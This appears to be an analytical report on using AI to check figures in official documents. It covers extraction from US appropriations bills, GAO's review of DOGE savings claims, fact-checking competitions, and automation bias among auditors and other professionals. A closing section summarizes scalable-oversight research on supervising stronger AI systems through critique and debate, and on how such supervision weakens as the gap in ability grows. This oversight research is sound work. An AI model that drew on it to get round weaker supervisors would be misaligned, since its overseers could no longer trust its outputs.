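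Suppose a city's annual report states that the city spent $4.2 million on road repairs in 2025. The model extracts the amount, the unit (millions of dollars), the label (road repairs) and the year. Code can then add the amount to the city's other spending and compare the sum with the printed total. It can also search the report for "$4.2 million" to check that the model did not invent the number, and compare the amount, label and year with the city's ledger.

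| Mistake | Adding up the total | Searching the report for the number | Comparing with the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model copies $4.2 million as $2.4 million | Caught | Caught, unless $2.4 million appears elsewhere | Caught |
| The model swaps the amounts for roads and parks | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| The model gives the wrong year for the whole table | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| The model reads thousands as millions throughout | Missed | Missed | Caught |
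| The model skips the figure | Caught | Missed | Caught only if the check starts from the ledger |
| A clerk entered the wrong amount in the ledger | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Code prevents arithmetic errors, and a text search exposes most invented numbers. Neither checks what a number means, so a correctly copied figure can still have the wrong label, year or unit, as with the public float of $78. Comparing figures with the ledger catches more mistakes, but not those in the ledger itself.

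### Spending provisions in 32 bills

An appropriations bill gives US federal agencies permission to spend money, and a large one can run to 1,500 pages. The public project congress-approp turns these bills into a database. For each provision in a bill, Claude records the amount, account, agency, type and fiscal year, and copies the start of the text. Ordinary code then checks the result and calculates the totals, as the project's *LLM Reliability and Guardrails* describes.

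The main check searches the bill for every extracted dollar amount. congress-approp's *Verify Extraction Accuracy* gives an example from a short bill on veterans' benefits. Claude extracted $2,285,513,000 for the "Compensation and Pensions" account. That amount appears only once in the bill, in a sentence that names the same account.

congress-approp's *Accuracy Metrics* gives results for 32 bills covering fiscal years 2019 to 2026. Claude extracted 34,568 provisions, which included 18,584 dollar amounts.

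| Result of the search | Amounts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Found in exactly one place | 10,468 | 56.3% |
| Found in several places | 8,115 | 43.7% |
| Not found | 1 | 0.005% |

This is strong evidence that Claude rarely invents amounts, but much weaker evidence that it matches them to the right programs. In the main spending bill for 2024, $5,000,000 appears 50 times. If Claude swapped one program's $5 million with another's $10 million, the search would still find both amounts and the total would still be correct.

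The copied wording makes it less likely that Claude linked an amount to the wrong account. The wording matched the bill character for character in 96.3% of provisions, and a program corrected the rest. If the matching passage contains both the amount and the account name, Claude probably connected them correctly.

But a match does not show that Claude classified the amount correctly. Suppose a bill gives an account $100 million, of which $30 million is for one program. If Claude labels the $30 million as separate spending, the database will show a total of $130 million, even though both amounts are in the bill, the wording matches, and the code added correctly. The project has no expert-labeled provisions to test against, so nobody knows how often Claude makes this kind of mistake.

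The project does test its totals, but the tests share this weakness. One compares the totals for eight bills with stored values, so it would detect a change but not a stored value that was wrong from the start. A separate Python script reproduces the 2024 bill's total of $846,137,099,554 to the dollar, but it uses the labels Claude assigned, so it confirms only the addition. According to congress-approp, extracting a bill again can change its total by up to 0.1%, which for this bill is about $850 million.

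The code also looks for missing provisions by checking whether each dollar amount in the bill appears in the database. It matched about 94% of the roughly 1,734 amounts in the 2024 bill. According to the documentation, most of the others are not new spending, such as limits on loan guarantees, but Claude can miss provisions in long bills. The code matched only 61% of the amounts in a stopgap spending bill, mainly because such bills cite many amounts from earlier laws.

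A language model also helped match provisions to federal account codes. Code matched 3,731 of the 6,685 provisions, the model matched 2,914, and 40 remained unmatched. A spot check of 20 of the model's matches found no mistakes, but with a sample that small, the true error rate could be as high as 14%, which would mean about 400 wrong codes.

The documentation contains a naturally occurring error that illustrates the limits of these checks. Its summary of all 32 bills gives total budget authority, the amount agencies may commit to spend, as $21.5 trillion, and the net figure, after subtracting canceled funds, as $840,360,231,845. The canceled funds it lists come to only $24.7 billion, which can't account for the difference. The $840 billion figure is mislabeled. It is the exact net total for three of the bills, which the documentation covers in more detail.

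### The savings claimed by DOGE

President Trump established the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) in January 2025 to cut federal spending. On a web page called the Wall of Receipts, DOGE listed contracts, grants and leases that it claimed to have ended, with the savings from each. By July 2026 the page showed claimed savings of about $110 billion from these three categories and $215 billion in total, including other categories such as workforce reductions.

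GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026), published on August 6, tested the $110 billion. Auditors matched entries on the page with the federal contract database, the public spending website USAspending.gov and the government's list of leases. They then tried to reproduce the savings, first with DOGE's stated formula and then with others. They also examined 21 contracts at the Defense Department and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) in detail.

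| Category | Claimed savings | Reproduced from records | Not reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | $61.0 billion | $16.8 billion with DOGE's formula, $12.7 billion with others | $24.3 billion by an unknown method, $7.2 billion from contracts GAO could not identify |
| Grants | $49.2 billion | $1.9 billion, with formulas other than DOGE's | $47.3 billion |
| Leases | $113 million | $31.8 million, after corrections | $81.1 million |

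GAO could therefore reproduce about $31 billion of the $110 billion using one formula or another. That figure is not the amount saved, and GAO gives no overall figure for real savings. GAO also cautions that the databases alone can't show whether DOGE's estimates are too high or too low.

DOGE calculates the savings from ending a contract by subtracting the money already committed from the contract's maximum value. If a contract allows up to $100 million of work and the agency has committed $40 million, ending it counts as a saving of $60 million, even if the agency never intended to order more. The formula also ignores the cost of settling with the contractor.

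Simple addition exposes one error on the page. The savings listed for 264 leases add up to $53.5 million, but DOGE gave the total as $113 million. Finding the other problems with the leases required outside records. The government was already ending 108 of them when DOGE came into existence, which accounts for $15.3 million. DOGE also overstated savings by another $7.3 million, mostly by counting leases that were still active. (With the addition error, these amounts come to $82.1 million, $1 million more than GAO's figure for the total overstatement. Some leases may belong to two groups.)

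DOGE claimed more than $1.7 billion in savings from one contract for computer support at military hospitals and clinics. After discussing the contract with defense officials, DOGE agreed to leave it alone. Nobody ended or reduced it, but the claimed saving stayed on the page.

In another case, DOGE claimed to have saved $28,377,949 on a contract to modernize financial management at a defense agency. Officials had reduced the contract's value by exactly that amount, but they later gave the same contractor a new $27.4 million contract to complete the same work, so the real saving was at most about $1 million. Checking the figure against only the original contract would have confirmed it, because the evidence against it was in the new contract.

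DOGE claimed about $7.5 billion in savings from the 21 contracts. GAO found that agencies had withdrawn $77.8 million of committed funds. Of that, $50.2 million came from a COVID-19 testing contract for which DOGE had claimed no savings, so the page could also understate savings. Agencies had reduced the maximum value of several contracts by much larger amounts, but they can raise those limits again or award new contracts. GAO chose most of the 21 contracts from the largest claims, so the sample does not represent the whole list.

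One figure may belong to the wrong contract. GAO's table shows that DOGE claimed $21,612,519 from an Air Force cloud computing contract, but the Air Force withdrew no funds from that contract. It withdrew exactly $21,612,519 from a different contract on the list. The match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The two contracts may be connected, or somebody may have mixed them up.

DOGE did not answer GAO's questions or comment on a draft of the report. *DOGE’s claim of $110B in savings was vastly inflated* (2026) reports that the White House and Elon Musk, who had led the effort, did not immediately respond to ABC News. Before GAO's review came out, a White House spokesman had told The Daily Beast that all the numbers were "rigorously scrubbed with agency procurement officials". That statement is hard to reconcile with the military health contract, since the officials responsible for the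 contract knew that nothing had changed.

News reports on the review added their own labeling errors. MeriTalk (2026) reported that DOGE had provided too little information to verify 96% of its claimed savings, but GAO's 96% applies only to grants. The unverified grant savings are about 43% of the $110 billion. ABC News reported that $27.4 billion in savings was never executed. GAO found only that agencies had not terminated the contracts behind that amount. The agencies may have cut some of those contracts in other ways.

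### Claims checked against retrieved evidence

Many public claims have no ledger to check against, so a checker has to find its own evidence. In 2025, CheckThat!, an annual competition for fact-checking programs, included a task on claims with numbers or dates. Each program received a claim and 100 passages from a search of web sources, and had to label the claim true, false or conflicting. Venktesh V, Setty and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 3 on Fact-Checking Numerical Claims*. The score is macro-F1, which averages the F1 for each label so that rare labels count as much as common ones.

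| Language | Best score | Other teams |
|---|---|---|
| English | 59.5% | 25.6% to 55.7% |
| Spanish | 50.3% | 24.4% to 36.0% |
| Arabic | 96.2% | 36.4% to 63.5% |

The team LIS won in all three languages. It used one open-weight model to break each claim into questions and another, trained on the task, to give the verdict. LIS scored 96.2% in Arabic, partly because that test had no conflicting claims and so was easier. Other teams scored low on the same test, so this was not the only reason. Venktesh V and colleagues also credit better retrieval and the verdict model's training.

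The lowest English score, 25.57%, is exactly what a program would get by calling every claim false, because 62% of the test claims were false. LIS was the only team to beat the organizers' earlier baseline in English, but the difference was not statistically significant. LIS also fell far short of the best score possible with the evidence supplied, so better searching alone would not have solved the problem. All the models date from spring 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do much better.

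The 2026 competition changed the task. According to CheckThat! Lab's *Task 2*, a language model first writes up to 20 explanations for each claim, each with a verdict. The competing program then ranks the explanations and uses the best ones to choose a final verdict. Chungkham, Venktesh V and colleagues investigate the same approach in *Think Right, Not More*, because a single line of reasoning can drift from the evidence partway through. Half of the 2026 score depends on the ranking, as *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* explains, so the 2026 and 2025 scores are not comparable. Overall results for 2026 are hard to find.

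Few studies compare the same model with and without code or sources. In the astrophysics test, Claude Code found only about five more numerical errors than Opus 4.7 alone, and the difference may not be due to running Python, since Claude Code can do other things too. Access to sources can make a checker worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, raised more false alarms about scientific references when it could look them up.

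### When the source is missing, private or wrong

A failed search shows only that a figure is unconfirmed, so a checker needs a label for unconfirmed figures as well as for right and wrong ones. The CheckThat! labels do not include one. A sample item for 2026 concerns a photograph that, according to several of the model's explanations, the evidence does not mention. Even so, nine of the 15 verdicts are "false" and six are "conflicting". The official answer is "conflicting", so a majority vote would have been wrong.

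GAO kept a separate category for claims it could not trace. The Wall of Receipts gave no identifying information for 27.8% of its contracts, including all 3,506 from the US Agency for International Development (USAID). The page had shown those details until March 2025, and GAO had downloaded them, which a checker that first looked at the page in April could not have done. With that copy and some further matching, GAO reduced the share of unidentified contracts to 13.8%.

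Other records were private, and a better language model would not have helped GAO get them. USAID did not respond to GAO's requests, and the State Department said it had no access to the information on terminated contracts in USAID's old systems. HHS sent its grant documents in April 2026, but a technical problem kept them from reaching GAO until June, too late for a full analysis.

An official record can also be out of date. State Department officials told GAO that several thousand USAID contracts had ended without anyone updating the federal database. A checker that relied on the database would wrongly flag DOGE's claim to have ended them. GAO expects the outdated records to have only a small effect on its own savings figures.

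The first version of DOGE's list, in February 2025, contained a much larger error. NPR's *DOGE released data about federal contract savings. It doesn't add up* (2025) reports that half of the original $16 billion in savings came from one immigration enforcement agreement. The contract database had listed its maximum value as $8 billion since 2022. According to DOGE, this was a typo for $8 million, and someone had corrected the database in January. That week, DOGE's page went through three versions:

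| Version | Savings on the page | Value in the linked record |
|---|---|---|
| Original | $8 billion | $8 million |
| Tuesday evening | $8 billion | $8 billion, in the old entry |
| Wednesday morning | $8 million | $8 billion, in the old entry |

A checker that compared the page with the record it linked to would have correctly flagged the original version. But it would then have accepted Tuesday's version, which was wrong by a factor of 1,000, and flagged Wednesday's, which used the corrected value. Even $8 million overstated the savings, because the agency had already ordered $3.5 million of work, leaving at most $4.5 million. To catch both errors, a checker would have to find the latest entry in the database as well as the one DOGE cited, and subtract the orders.

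## How people use a checker's output, and when they rely on it too much

A checker only points to possible errors, so a person usually decides what to do about them. That person can go wrong in three ways:

- accepting a false flag and changing a figure that was right
- overlooking an error because the checker did not flag it
- ignoring a true flag because too many earlier flags were false

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes the terms researchers use. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. It leads to errors of commission, in which people follow a machine's bad advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the machine did not flag. Disuse is the neglect of a useful machine, and false alarms are a common cause.

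People accept false flags partly because a flag comes with a confident explanation, and agreeing takes less time than checking. For instance, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged a conflict in Lovering and colleagues' draft, but its explanation placed the error in the sentence that was correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two reasons why people follow wrong advice from machines: they overlook signs of the error, or they trust the machine's judgment more than their own.

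An auditor can overlook an error even if the checker works perfectly. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, describes how in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026). An AI tool searches contracts for leases and summarizes those sections. The auditor mistakes the result for a summary of the whole contracts, and so does not look for other obligations that belong in the accounts. (The web version of this guidance carries a notice that an AI tool converted it from a PDF and that no human verified the result. One of its sentences appears twice, the first time with a word missing.)

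The harm from such omissions depends on how good the checker is. Suppose an auditor working alone finds five of ten errors, and a checker finds eight. If they search independently, they will find about nine between them. An auditor who looks only at what the checker flags will find eight, still more than five. But if the checker finds only four, that auditor will also find four, one fewer than without the checker.

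People naturally ignore flags from a checker that is usually wrong. With a single prompt, only 6.3% of the radiology reports that o3 flagged had a confirmed error. Whether such flags are worth checking depends on how much harm a missed error would do. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a study of the time that AI saves, assumes that one check takes three minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours. On those assumptions, a flag is worth checking if it has more than a 0.5% chance of being right (3 minutes divided by 600), so even o3's flags would be worth checking. An Estonian legislator could reasonably skip the pedantic flags from Apsakaleidja, but might then also skip one about a missing tax.

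### Teachers who trusted AI and auditors who didn't

Recent experiments have found both too much trust in AI and too little. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment by Rigissa Megalokonomou and two colleagues, published in June 2026, with more than 1,300 teachers in Greece. The teachers saw a student's work with a grade that was deliberately too harsh or too lenient. The researchers randomly told some that a fellow teacher had given the grade and others that an AI system had. Teachers corrected lenient grades about equally often in both groups, but they were significantly less likely to correct a harsh grade if they thought it came from AI.

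The AI label made teachers worse at rejecting overly harsh grades but no worse at noticing overly lenient ones. A harsh grade is like a false flag, since it finds fault with work that deserved better, and a lenient grade is like a missed error. The comparison is loose because the teachers always had a grade to judge, while an auditor has nothing to judge when a checker raises no flag.

The size of the effect is unclear. The school says the AI label widened the "grading fairness gap" by 22%, but it does not give the correction rates. A gap of 10 percentage points, for example, would have grown to only 12.2. The experiment also measured only the difference the label made, and teachers may have left many wrong grades uncorrected in both groups.

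Auditors can also rely too little on AI-supported advice. Moone (2026), in *Study: How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice*, describes two experiments with experienced auditors recruited through firms in the Netherlands. Some auditors first wrote about their strongest professional skills and others about their weakest. They then worked through an audit case that included high-quality advice based partly on AI. Those who had written about a weakness were more likely to discount the advice severely.

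According to the researchers, a firm's emphasis on AI makes some experienced auditors feel inadequate, and they defend themselves by rejecting what AI produces. In experiments described by the Illinois CPA Society (2026), auditors mostly ranked analytical thinking among their strongest skills, and data analytics and IT among their weakest. A survey covered in Accounting Today's *Auditors worry AI undermines professional judgment, trust* also found distrust. Most respondents were not comfortable using AI for analysis that supports decisions, and 79% of auditors considered algorithmic bias at least a moderate risk.

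Moone writes that the researchers call the effects strong, but the article gives no figures. The advice in the case was good, so the results don't show whether auditors who feel more secure would accept bad advice too. The Greek experiment suggests they might. Teachers who described themselves as confident with technology were among the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade, as were younger teachers and those with postgraduate degrees.

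### Doctors and wrong advice

Doctors have long used automated checkers such as computer-aided detection software, which marks suspicious areas on a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an older study in which incorrect marks made readers miss cancers they had correctly identified without the software. A likely reason is that readers looked less carefully at areas the software had not marked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes similar omissions in aviation with automated systems that did not use AI.

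The paper on medical imaging also describes an experiment by Dratsch et al., in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale. The AI suggestion was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced readers chose the correct rating in only 19.8% of cases when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 79.7% otherwise. For very experienced readers, the share fell to 45.5%, from 82.3%. If the higher figures come from cases with correct suggestions, part of the drop reflects the loss of good advice. Even so, very experienced readers were wrong in more than half of the cases with bad advice.

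People may follow bad advice from a colleague as readily as bad advice from AI. In an experiment by Gaube et al., humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labeled some of it as coming from AI. Inaccurate advice reduced participants' accuracy regardless of the label. The Greek teachers did respond to the label, so it is still unclear when the source matters.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) offers some more reassuring evidence. It found automation bias in nine studies (though it splits these into groups of five, two and three, which add up to ten) and none in four others. The bias was weak or absent when experts did a task from their own work. Many of the studies with stronger effects used paid online workers, who had little reason to take care. Auditors checking accounts are experts doing their own work, so they may be less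 prone to the bias than the online workers. But the radiologists and teachers were also experts doing familiar tasks, and many of them still accepted wrong answers.

### AI in audits today

Regulators have little data on whether auditors rely too much on AI. For its *Thematic Review* (2025), the FRC asked the six largest UK audit firms how they approve and monitor automated tools. None of the firms formally measured how the tools affected audit quality. When they monitored a tool, they mainly counted how many teams used it, typically for licensing. This finding covers all automated tools, only some of which used AI, although Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI's impact on audit quality* (2025) presented it as a finding about AI. The firms answered in 2024, when they used generative AI mostly for chatbots and other productivity aids.

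Audit firms' use of AI has since grown. According to the FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026), some firms now use generative AI to perform audit procedures and write documentation, although inspectors saw limited use in the audits they examined. The FRC plans to review how the largest firms control and monitor their use of it. Umesh (2026), in *FRC issues guidance on audit quality management systems*, reported on December 4 that the FRC had published two more papers, one on how firms can monitor whether their quality controls work. In November, the FRC had issued guidance on how auditors can stay independent when they use AI and other technology.

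Bloomberg Law's *Finance Executives Set High Bar as Outside Auditors Turn to AI* (2026) reports that half of the US finance leaders in a survey said AI had improved their latest audit. The survey covered audits for 2024, and finance leaders are poor judges of the errors an auditor missed, because their own staff probably missed them too.

Officials at the PCAOB have given mixed signals:

- In November 2025 Christina Ho, a board member, said that the regulator had fallen behind on technology, and called for guidance on how firms should validate and document their use of AI. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025) covers the speech.
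- In December 2025 the acting chair, George Botic, said that AI had improved risk assessment and let auditors focus on matters of judgment, but also raised the problem of overreliance, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin*.
- In September 2026 the current chair, Jim Logothetis, said that AI would make accounting stronger but could do only part of an auditor's job, as Hood (2026), in *PCAOB's Logothetis*, reported.

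GAO, the government's own auditor, lists ten AI projects as of March 2026, five of them in operation. One of the five searches audit findings in a federal database, and another converts PDFs and similar documents into tables for analysis. GAO does not describe any of the ten as checking a document's figures for errors. Staff must review AI-generated content before using it in GAO's work, and the content must rest on sources they can verify.

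Congress wants more AI in audits of the Defense Department. A 2025 budget law set aside $200 million for AI in the department's financial audits (Shuppy and Moller, 2025, *How AI Could Play a Role in Making Government Work*). Section 1007 of the defense act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Secretary of Defense and the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force to encourage the use of AI or machine learning in the department's audits "to the greatest extent practicable" (ETO AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1007*). It also requires the director of the department's AI office to oversee adoption in financial management, in coordination with the department's research chief and inspector general. Section 1007 addresses underuse of AI, but it does not mention accuracy or human review, which would help to prevent overreliance.

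### Who answers for a missed error

If an AI tool misses an error in a company's accounts, the auditor is still responsible for the audit. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) states that "the human auditor is always accountable". A draft ethics statement for UK accountants, published in June 2026, takes the same position, according to ACCA's *AI related risks in audit*.

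Not every missed error is a breach of the rules, because an audit provides reasonable assurance, not a guarantee. A regulator would have to ask whether the auditor had enough evidence for the opinion. The answer may depend on choices the firm made long before the audit began.

The FRC's guidance also describes a tool that scores contracts for the risk that a company has recorded revenue wrongly. The auditor tests only the contracts that score above a threshold, and does not have to review the scores one by one. If a contract with wrongly recorded revenue gets a low score, the auditor may still have followed the firm's method exactly, and the cause could be the threshold or weak testing of the tool before the firm approved it. The auditor must still watch for signs that the untested contracts are riskier than expected. The FRC warns that auditors may wrongly believe they have no responsibility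 for contracts the tool did not select.

In the United States, a PCAOB standard requires auditors to investigate the items flagged by technology they use to test individual items, according to CalCPA's *AI standard setting regulation in audit part 1*. The rule is not specific to AI, but an auditor could hardly defend ignoring a true flag on the grounds that the previous 20 were false. The rule also means that a checker with many false alarms creates a lot of extra work. Another PCAOB standard, QC 1000, sets requirements for firms' quality control and takes effect on December 15, 2026 (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB shares questions and answers resource on QC 1000*).

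Pressure from a supervisor can affect how people use a tool. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* describes an experiment in which auditors' judgment could be biased by how sophisticated they thought a data tool was. The researchers concluded that this effect disappears when a supervisor has expressed concern that auditors aren't sensitive enough to evidence of a misstatement. Such a warning is easy to give, but it might also make auditors spend more time on false flags, and it doesn't give them more time to look for unflagged errors.

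### Training

Many firms and regulators recommend training. Seethamraju and Hecimovic studied how audit firms deal with automation bias, complacency and loss of skill, and found that firms were prepared to limit where auditors use AI tools, match the tools to suitable tasks and train junior staff. The AICPA, the main US accounting body, issued advice on AI in October 2026 that calls for stronger controls, supervision and skepticism (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*). The FRC reports that some UK firms now look for curiosity when they hire, partly because of the risk of overreliance.

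These steps are sensible, but there is little evidence that they reduce missed errors. General familiarity with technology did not protect the Greek teachers. Megalokonomou argues that training has to show people when their own judgment is likely to fail, as well as tell them that AI can be wrong. Her team is developing a program for teachers. In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters have proposed two experiments on auditors. They predict that automating work with generative AI will reduce auditors' motivation and worsen their judgment on later tasks.

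### Checking before seeing the flags

Reviewers could search a document themselves before they see what the checker flagged. This approach has better experimental support than training. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on AI when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. The FRC's guidance includes a similar step in its example of an AI summary of board minutes, where the auditor must also read the minutes.

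Checking a document before seeing the AI's output could also help people find errors that the AI misses. In the 45 financial reports that Lovering and colleagues collected, GPT-5 and the analysts mostly found different errors. If the analysts had started from GPT-5's list, they might have stopped before finding some of the errors it missed.

But a firm that still searches every document by hand saves no time. It could instead have auditors search first only in the parts where an error would do the most harm, such as revenue and debt.

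### Showing the evidence for a flag

A checker can also show the passages and calculations behind each flag. According to *Trusting the Tool*, such explanations can increase overreliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A flag on a wrong total meets that condition, because adding up five rows is much easier than searching a long report for the error. The condition may not hold for a flag on a doubtful accounting judgment.

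GPT-4.1 raised a false alarm about Cisco because it treated a partial list of assets as complete. Showing the calculation would not have exposed this mistake. A checker that stated its assumptions might prevent some mistakes of this kind, but explanations of flagged items cannot reveal errors the checker missed.

### Planting errors to test reviewers

A firm could plant known errors in documents, or false flags in a checker's output, and count how many its reviewers catch. The experiment with Greek teachers used deliberately wrong grades to measure whether teachers noticed them. It did not test whether regular exercises of this kind keep people alert, and evidence for that among auditors is hard to find. The firm would need a reliable way to remove every planted error before the accounts are published.

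*Counting the Bandages* reports a test in which an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked drafts with planted errors by looking up lines in company accounts. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three, and 100% with nine. Its first lookup found the faulty line about twice as often as a random choice would have, but each extra lookup added only 8 or 9 percentage points on average. The test used only 25 faulty drafts for each number of lookups, and people might search differently.

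### Sampling what the checker did not flag

Checking a random sample of unflagged pages is the most direct protection against missed errors. If a reviewer checks 100 such pages and finds no errors, the error rate among all unflagged pages is probably below 3%. An error-free sample of about 300 pages lowers that limit to 1%. Both figures use 95% confidence and assume that the reviewer would notice any error on the sampled pages. A firm can also use the sample to estimate the checker's recall (the share of errors it catches) on the firm's own documents, which it cannot do from the flags alone.

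Checking every line is worthwhile only if errors are common or serious enough. In *Counting the Bandages*, nine lookups take 27 minutes and a missed error counts as 600 lost minutes, so it makes sense to check every line if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. When the researchers told Sonnet 5.5 the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but not in the way their theory predicted.

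In the earlier example with Sonnet 4, about 1.2% of unflagged filings contained an error. Using the study's figures, fully checking those filings would take more time than it saved. If a missed error wasted 40 hours instead of ten, the break-even error rate would fall to 1.1%, and a full check would save slightly more time than it took. A real filing takes much longer than 27 minutes to check, but a missed error in one can also waste far more than 40 hours. A firm that never samples its unflagged filings would not know if its own error rate was ten times higher than in this example.

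## Whether AI checking can serve as oversight at scale

People can check a sample of documents by hand, but nobody can read everything that governments, companies and researchers publish, and AI systems now write some of it. Scalable oversight, an idea from research on supervising AI, refers to methods that let people supervise work too large or too hard for them to check unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. An official document poses a similar problem even if people wrote it, because it can contain thousands of figures and draw on knowledge that its readers lack.

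Most of these methods assume that confirming an error is easier than finding it. If so, a model can search for errors, and a person can judge the results without being as capable or as thorough as the model.

### Confirming an error

The assumption holds well for a wrong sum. In the enrollment table that was off by 53 pupils, a reader who knows where to look can add up the five rows in seconds, but finding that table in a long bond disclosure takes much longer.

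A wrong classification is harder to confirm. To check the company in FIND that listed revenue as a short-term liability, a reader has to know the accounting rule and find out when the company expects to record the revenue. FIND's experts often disagreed about GPT-5's flags, so even when they knew where to look, they could not always settle whether something was wrong.

Tests of language models show a similar pattern. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 models solve problems and check solutions. They measured how much more often a solution was right if a model had accepted it than if it had not been checked. The gains were largest on certain mathematical and logical tasks.

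Sometimes checking an answer is as hard as producing it. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six small open-weight models questions about medical images, then asked each model in a fresh session whether its own answer was right. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers. When the researchers hid a wrong answer from the model and had it solve the question again, it made the same or a compatible mistake 79.0% of the time.

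A narrower test worked better. The model had to name a visible detail that would distinguish its answer from a rival answer, then look for that detail without seeing either answer. The share of wrong answers accepted was 14.6 percentage points lower than with the best method that only hid the answer. The models were small and the task was visual, so the 71% is a poor guide to how current models read accounts. But the same approach may help with checking accounts, because a flag on a doubtful classification is easier to judge if the checker names the fact that would settle it, such as the date when the company expects to record the revenue.

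Even where the assumption holds, it applies only to flags, which a reader can confirm by looking in one or two places. Confirming that an unflagged document has no errors means searching all of it again.

### Critique and debate

In critique, a model lists the flaws it sees in a piece of work, and a person or another model judges the list. The checkers in the FIND tests worked this way. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge who may know less than either of them decides. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one.

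Early results were encouraging. Bowman and colleagues found that people who chatted with an unreliable model answered difficult questions better than either did alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that critique models from 2022 and 2024 helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, but also flagged some that did not exist.

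In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalyzed the data from the 2022 chat experiment and found that participants were less likely to answer factual questions correctly when they exchanged more than one message with the model. Part of the gain may therefore have come from people giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's. This strategy raises scores without anyone catching the model in a mistake, and it works less well as models learn more of what people know. In the team's own experiments with a GPT-4 model from 2023, neither of two simple forms of help gave an overall advantage. Participants who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

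In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested how well models could critique long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, an artificial language. Experts had judged whether the reasoning was correct and described any errors. A model had to decide whether a solution was flawed and, if so, name the error. The table compares the best models, all from 2024 or 2025, with human experts on some of the material.

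| Material | Correct or flawed? (F1), model / experts | Names the error, model / experts |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 94% / 55% | 80% / 34% |
| Surgery, sentence by sentence | 94% / 94% | 82% / 85% |
| Lojban, sentence by sentence | 90% / 92% | 87% / 87% |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 97% / 89% | 77% / 60% |
| Arguments that reach the right verdict for a wrong reason | Not tested | 40% / 26% |

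The best models matched or beat the experts on most of this material, although the medical exam comparison is with a single clinician. The last row matters most for flags, because a reader may accept a flag whose verdict is right without noticing that its explanation is wrong. Both models and experts missed most of these faults. (The paper contains a natural error here. It gives the 40.1% score a 95% confidence interval of 74.1% to 86.7%, which does not include 40.1%. The same interval appears beside the medical score of 80.4%, so somebody probably copied it into the wrong row.)

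Newer work suggests when a critic helps. Elasky and colleagues had weaker models judge stronger models' computer programs and puzzle solutions, with and without a critic. The critic raised the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. It made no difference in the other two. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement over a single independent critique. The critic helped only if it could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could, and if the judge tested its claims instead of just summarizing them. This is promising for auditing, since a reader can test a critic's claim that a total is wrong by redoing the addition. But with only five pairs, some other difference between the models could explain the results.

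Debate can help people too. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known facts about science and technology. People chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterward. The improvement is statistically significant, but guessing would give 50%. Hearing from a single advocate did not help. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance.

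Supervision also gets harder as the gap in ability widens. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) uses the Elo rating system from chess to estimate how often a weaker AI system would successfully supervise a stronger one in four games. At a gap of 400 points, where the stronger player in chess should score about 91% of the points, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other three games.

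### Correlated errors

A second checker might catch what the first one misses, but it helps less if their errors are correlated, meaning that both tend to make mistakes on the same items.

Suppose each of two checkers misses 36% of errors, as GPT-5 did in FIND. If their misses are independent, both will miss about 13% of errors (0.36 × 0.36). In general, if each checker has a miss rate of q and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share of errors that both miss is q² + ρq(1 − q). The first term is the result for independent checkers, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation.

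| Correlation | Errors that both checkers miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13% |
| 0.39 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 24% |
| 0.6 | 27% |
| 1 | 36% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the pair would miss about as many errors as GPT-5.5 missed by itself.

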